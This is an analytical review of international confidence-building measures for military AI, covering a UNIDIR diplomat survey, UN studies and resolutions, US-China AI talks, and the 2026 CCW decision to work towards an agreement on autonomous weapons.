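On average, delegates rated national strategies and civilian research higher for acceptability than for impact. They expected domain-specific measures to have the most impact of any measure on the list, but were less willing to accept them. Puscas suggests that the prospect of a political commitment put some states off. Military talks, which also deal with high-risk uses, scored well for both acceptability and impact, and required only dialogue.

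Puscas reads the top score for national strategies as a sign that states consider them important and easy to adopt. The wording probably also helped, because the measure is for states that do not yet have a strategy, and governments that already have one give up nothing by supporting it. The scores for legal reviews show a similar pattern. Delegates found paying for training more acceptable (3.3) than publishing information about their own procedures (3.0).

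The new expert group came last on both scores. Puscas attributes this partly to fear of duplication and to the burden on small delegations, though she notes that some respondents rated new international mechanisms highly. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Talks between national experts on AI safety scored higher than a new forum for the same purpose, so the low score was not a rejection of the subject.

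These numbers are weak evidence. UNIDIR chose the participants, and Puscas does not say how many people voted. If there were 20, two of them changing their score by one point would move an average by 0.1. The published averages are also rounded, so the gap for military talks could be zero. Because the answers are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether rivals agreed or whether the enthusiasm came from states with little military AI to disclose. Puscas calls the results illustrative and says a larger group might have answered differently.

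Puscas concludes that states are clearly interested in CBMs and that the main obstacle is how far they will commit. The survey is better evidence of the obstacle than of the interest. Of the 32 averages, 28 were at 3.0 or above, but delegates can approve an idea in a closed meeting without committing their state to anything. She recommends exercises in which states work through concrete scenarios. These would reveal more, because delegates would have to say what they would disclose and to whom.

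### CBMs and the fight over a treaty

Puscas suggests that a code of conduct received moderate scores because some states saw merit in it but feared that promoting it would weaken their demand for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The ten states behind the 2022 roadmap for a new protocol had already insisted that CBMs must not replace one, as had the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries. Russia, by contrast, wrote about CBMs as part of collective security without tying them to a treaty.

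The United Kingdom said that CBMs do not rule out a treaty and that states would still need them to put one into practice. Romansky similarly argues that CBMs are useful alongside binding law and may help to bring it about. They are right that CBMs and a treaty are compatible, but this doesn't fully answer the treaty's supporters, who are worried about tactics. In a group that decides by consensus, a government that opposes new law can point to a voluntary code as proof of progress and ask for more time. A survey of diplomats can't settle whether CBMs will lead towards a treaty or delay it, because that depends on what their sponsors do next.

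### AI companies and rival governments

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop that examined CBMs from the companies' perspective. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) concentrated on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. They cited Puscas's framing paper and noted that the CCW's focus on weapons leaves out many such systems, even though these could influence a conflict.

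Their participants came from AI labs, government, universities and civil society. They proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, watermarks on AI-generated content, joint exercises (including attempts to find a model's weaknesses), and shared safety data. AI labs could carry out several of these without a diplomatic agreement. At Puscas's workshop, the need to involve industry was one of many views raised.

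The proceedings also describe what might go wrong. States have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and outsiders often cannot check. Participants could not agree on which kinds of behaviour should count as an incident. A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary.

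In September 2026, the United States and China took up the idea of a channel for AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes the American account of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, which announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents involving it. The Chinese statement was more general, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan treats the arrangements as CBMs and notes that they cannot be enforced or verified. Neither statement, as she quotes them, makes clear whether a military officer could use the channel to explain an incident such as a stray drone.

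## National strategies and UN negotiations, 2024 to 2026

Diplomats in Puscas's survey found no proposal easier to accept than a commitment to write a national AI strategy. In October 2024, five months after the workshop, UNIDIR published its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, which advised governments on writing a strategy for security and defence. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who was also working on a doctorate in law, drafted the guidelines, and Puscas was one of three reviewers. The project had already consulted states in focus groups in March 2024, so it did not come out of Puscas's survey.

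Afina was trying to fill a gap in national AI strategies. More and more governments had one, but only a handful of the documents had a section on security and defence, and even fewer dealt only with that subject. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General had urged states to write strategies for responsible AI, and the Netherlands had held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's call to action described national strategies as key to using military AI responsibly.

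### How to write a strategy

The first part of the guidelines covers procedure. A government starts by deciding what the strategy is for, what it will cover and who is responsible for what. It consults its own agencies and outsiders, and assesses regional politics, international law, ethics, technical standards and the risks of AI. Then it drafts the document and decides whether to publish it. After adoption it needs an implementation plan with deadlines, and ways to oversee, verify and review the work. Afina also looks for lessons in cybersecurity, nuclear security, biological and chemical security, and civilian AI, much as Puscas had done for confidence-building measures.

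The second part covers what the strategy should contain, under twelve headings from data practices to emergency response. Several topics match problems Puscas had written about. States should consider whether their training data is appropriate, what a system's accuracy rate means when its outputs are only probabilities, and how to train the people who will use it. They should also record and analyse incidents and set up an emergency response team. A state whose drone strays across a border would need both, because it can't explain the crossing to its neighbour until it knows what went wrong.

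Together the two parts have 103 numbered topics, which is a lot for a small defence ministry. Afina acknowledges that writing a strategy takes considerable time and resources, and advises governments to treat the first version as a starting point to revise. The guidelines are meant to show governments without a strategy what writing one involves, and to help those that already have one check it for omissions.

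UNIDIR released the 2024 text as a draft so that governments and others could comment on it. It published the final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence*, on 19 October 2026. UNIDIR describes the final version as covering technical, legal and political considerations. The credits to Afina as drafter and Puscas as reviewer are for the 2024 draft.

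### Whether a strategy reassures other countries

Most of Afina's reasons for having a strategy are domestic. A strategy shows a government what technology it has, stops agencies from working against each other, helps to secure money and staff, and lets the public see what the armed forces intend. But Afina writes that a strategy also gives other countries clarity about a state's aims and approach, and that this clarity "serves as a confidence-building measure". A strategy can also show how a state interprets international law, which is useful because governments agree that the law applies to military AI but disagree about how.

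The argument is reasonable, because a neighbour that knows which uses of AI a government has ruled out, and which office is in charge, has less to guess at in a crisis. But it holds only if the government publishes the strategy, and Afina leaves that decision to each state. A secret strategy could still bring most of the domestic benefits, but it would not build confidence abroad. Publishing could also alarm a rival if the strategy announced ambitious plans for autonomous weapons.

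Three months earlier, Puscas had been more cautious about how much strategies can build trust between adversaries. Her position is compatible with Afina's, since Afina claims only that clarity helps. How much it helps probably depends on whether outsiders can check any of what a strategy says. They can call a promised contact point to see whether anyone answers, but they can't easily check whether an army tests its software as carefully as promised in its strategy.

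### The joint study of 2025

Until late 2024, UN discussion of military AI was mostly about autonomous weapons. REAIM and a separate Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI had widened the debate, but neither included every state. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain. It recognised that armed forces use AI for much more than weapons and invited states, international organisations and others to submit views on the opportunities and risks.

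UNIDIR responded with *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace and Security* (2025), a study it submitted to the UN under the resolution. UNIDIR researchers Giacomo Persi Paoli, Afina, Sarah Grand-Clément, Puscas, Shimona Mohan and Jessica Abowitz wrote it together, drawing on years of work at the institute.

Persi Paoli and colleagues begin with a problem of definition. Some countries' armed forces do little besides prepare for war, while others also police the streets, guard borders, fight organised crime or bring relief after disasters. A rule for "military AI" would therefore cover a facial-recognition system at a border post run by the armed forces, but not the same system in a country where civilian police run it. Persi Paoli and colleagues treat these differences as useful context and want international rules to be flexible enough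 to allow for them. However, that flexibility could let two states adopt the same rule and apply it to different things.

The study covers benefits as well as risks, as some delegates at Puscas's workshop had wanted. AI can help commanders analyse a battlefield faster, predict when equipment will need repair, and give soldiers realistic simulations to train in. The six also think it could improve compliance with the laws of war, for example by building an assessment of proportionality into planning. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether AI improves compliance will depend partly on the problems that Puscas studied in 2022. A commander who accepts the software's estimate without checking it may be less careful than one who had to work it out with a lawyer.

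Persi Paoli and colleagues divide the risks into three groups:

- **Technological.** Poor or biased data can lead to unpredictable and harmful results, and attackers can exploit weaknesses in the software. When nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its output, it is also harder to investigate an alleged war crime.
- **Security.** Fast, automated decisions may cause miscalculation and escalation. States may enter an arms race, armed groups may get hold of the technology, and AI-generated disinformation may disrupt military operations.
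- **Legal, policy and ethical.** States disagree about whether existing law is enough and about who is responsible for what an AI system does, especially when someone dies.

Much of this, including miscalculation, escalation and proliferation, also appears in Puscas's 2023 taxonomy. The main difference is the third group, since her taxonomy had no separate category for law and ethics.

### A road map with a UN process at the top

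The study ends with ten steps: one for the UN, two for regional organisations and seven for national governments.

Persi Paoli and five colleagues recommend a regular UN process covering military AI as a whole. States would first agree on core principles and could later develop these into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct or a political declaration with technical protocols for testing. They would also use the process to develop confidence-building measures, involve companies and researchers, and organise help for states with less expertise. Governments could take up any of these tasks separately, but Persi Paoli and colleagues expect them to work better together.

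Regional organisations would develop CBMs and guidelines suited to local conditions, then discuss them with other regions. This partly addresses a concern raised at the 2024 workshop that local standards could not later be extended elsewhere. Regular exchanges would reveal differences between regions early, but would not oblige anyone to remove them.

The national steps are more detailed, and a state can take all of them without waiting for a UN agreement. A government should write a strategy, set up bodies to review AI projects, be open about its use of AI and clear about who is accountable for it, manage its data well, oversee each system from design to retirement, train its people, and update its doctrine and rules of engagement.

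The recommendation for a UN process is hard to reconcile with what diplomats told Puscas, since a new expert group on CBMs was the least popular idea in her survey. The study in effect proposes making CBMs one task among several in a single forum. That would be less wasteful than a separate group for each subject, but delegations of two or three people would still have more meetings to attend, and a dispute over principles could delay CBMs that states would otherwise accept.

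### Military AI after resolution 79/239

The Secretary-General has since issued a report on military AI, and the General Assembly has adopted another resolution, 80/58. UNIDIR's article on its 2026 conference on AI, security and ethics cites these documents, the REAIM summits and the growing number of national strategies as signs of a shift from abstract debate to implementation. They show that governments are paying more attention, but better evidence of implementation would be an army changing how it tests or uses a system because of them.

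UNIDIR now also runs a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which it calls its "global, permanent platform" for AI governance in this field (UNIDIR, 2026). As part of a research institute, the centre can bring governments together but can't negotiate for them, so it can't replace the UN process that the road map recommends.

UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI*, published on 18 September 2026, looks for lessons in the UN's work on cybersecurity, including on accountability and confidence-building. Its *Agentic AI and International Security*, published on 5 November 2026, is about systems that pursue a goal without instructions at every step. UNIDIR had held an event on these systems at the UN in New York a year earlier. The invitation, *From intelligence to agency* (2025), presented the systems' speed as a possible military advantage, because they could coordinate and act before a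 human operator had time to react. It listed weaker human oversight and accountability among the risks, particularly when it is unclear who was behind an action.

### The decision on autonomous weapons

The older talks on autonomous weapons moved faster in 2026 than they had for years. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems met for ten days, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. Its working draft described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The GGE deliberately left open the legal nature of the instrument it was drafting. Some phrases were still in square brackets, which usually mark text that states have not settled.

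Under that wording, any future rules would apparently not cover Puscas's borderline case, in which software finds and classifies a target but an operator decides whether to fire. They would apparently also exclude the intelligence tools and planning software that she worried about in 2023. An operator who approves every recommendation the software produces may have little more control than one who supervises an autonomous weapon, but the software that makes recommendations would be left to the newer and much less advanced talks on military AI in general.

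UNIDIR used the 2026 sessions to have delegates work through practical cases. On 3 March it previewed a field manual on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. During the second session it held four morning workshops based on similar scenarios. The UNODA programme names UNIDIR as the organiser but lists no speakers. The format resembles the exercises Puscas had recommended in 2024. She wanted delegates to work out what they would tell each other about their systems and in a crisis, but in the workshops they discussed whether a particular attack would be lawful.

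SIPRI held a side event in March on buying military AI. The topic is relevant to Puscas's interface study because the buyer specifies how people will interact with a weapon. Much of the legal review and testing also happens during procurement. If a ministry leaves the operator's screen out of the contract, better training later can only partly make up for it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to a UN transcript of the meeting where the chair presented it. In 2021 it could not agree even on how to write up its conclusions. In the closing discussion, according to another UN transcript, Türkiye praised the group's draft elements as a solid basis for further work, under a mandate that the CCW's review conference would decide.

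That conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and on 21 November the CCW's members agreed to work towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

The previous review conference, in December 2021, failed to agree on a negotiating process for autonomous weapons, so this is progress. The members are still divided over whether the result should be binding. Negotiators could draft most of a text without settling that question, but governments will fight harder over definitions if they expect a treaty than if they expect a voluntary code, because a treaty's definitions may bind their own forces.

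### What has become of the ten measures

States have moved closer to some of the ten ideas that Puscas presented to diplomats in May 2024. The table shows the later step closest to each idea and how far that step has progressed.

| Measure | Closest later step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National strategies | REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* stressed their importance in September 2024 | Encouraged by a summit |
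| AI safety standards | Persi Paoli and colleagues suggested technical instruments on AI assurance | Researchers' proposal |
| Legal reviews | The same study called for repeated reviews at national level | Researchers' proposal |
| Military-to-military talks | The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Announced, military role unclear |
| Civilian research | UNIDIR's draft guidelines covered work with universities and industry | Researchers' proposal |
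| Domain-specific measures | CCW members decided to work towards an agreement on autonomous weapons | Aim agreed, rules still to come |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | The same decision could lead to a voluntary code | One possible outcome |
| Testing | The 2025 study suggested protocols for testing and evaluation | Researchers' proposal |
| Non-proliferation | The draft guidelines covered exports and proliferation risks | Researchers' proposal |
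| New expert group on CBMs | The 2025 study proposed a UN process that would include CBMs | Researchers' proposal |

Governments are responsible for the closest step to only four of the ten measures, and none of the four steps is an exact match. The American and Chinese announcement concerned "super intelligence", while Puscas meant discussions between armed forces about doctrine and dangerous scenarios. The talks on autonomous weapons could produce a code of conduct, but most of the states involved want a treaty. The *Blueprint for Action* is the closest match, and it called for something many governments already intended to do.

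The timing also gives little reason to credit her list for later decisions. The Secretary-General and the first REAIM summit had both called for national strategies in 2023, a year before she published the list. States had been arguing about rules for autonomous weapons for a decade. Puscas had gathered many of the ten ideas from existing debates, so a later decision that resembles one of them may have come from the same debates.

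The six measures that are still only researchers' proposals include some of the least demanding. A single government could start publishing lessons from testing or paying to train legal reviewers now, without a treaty.
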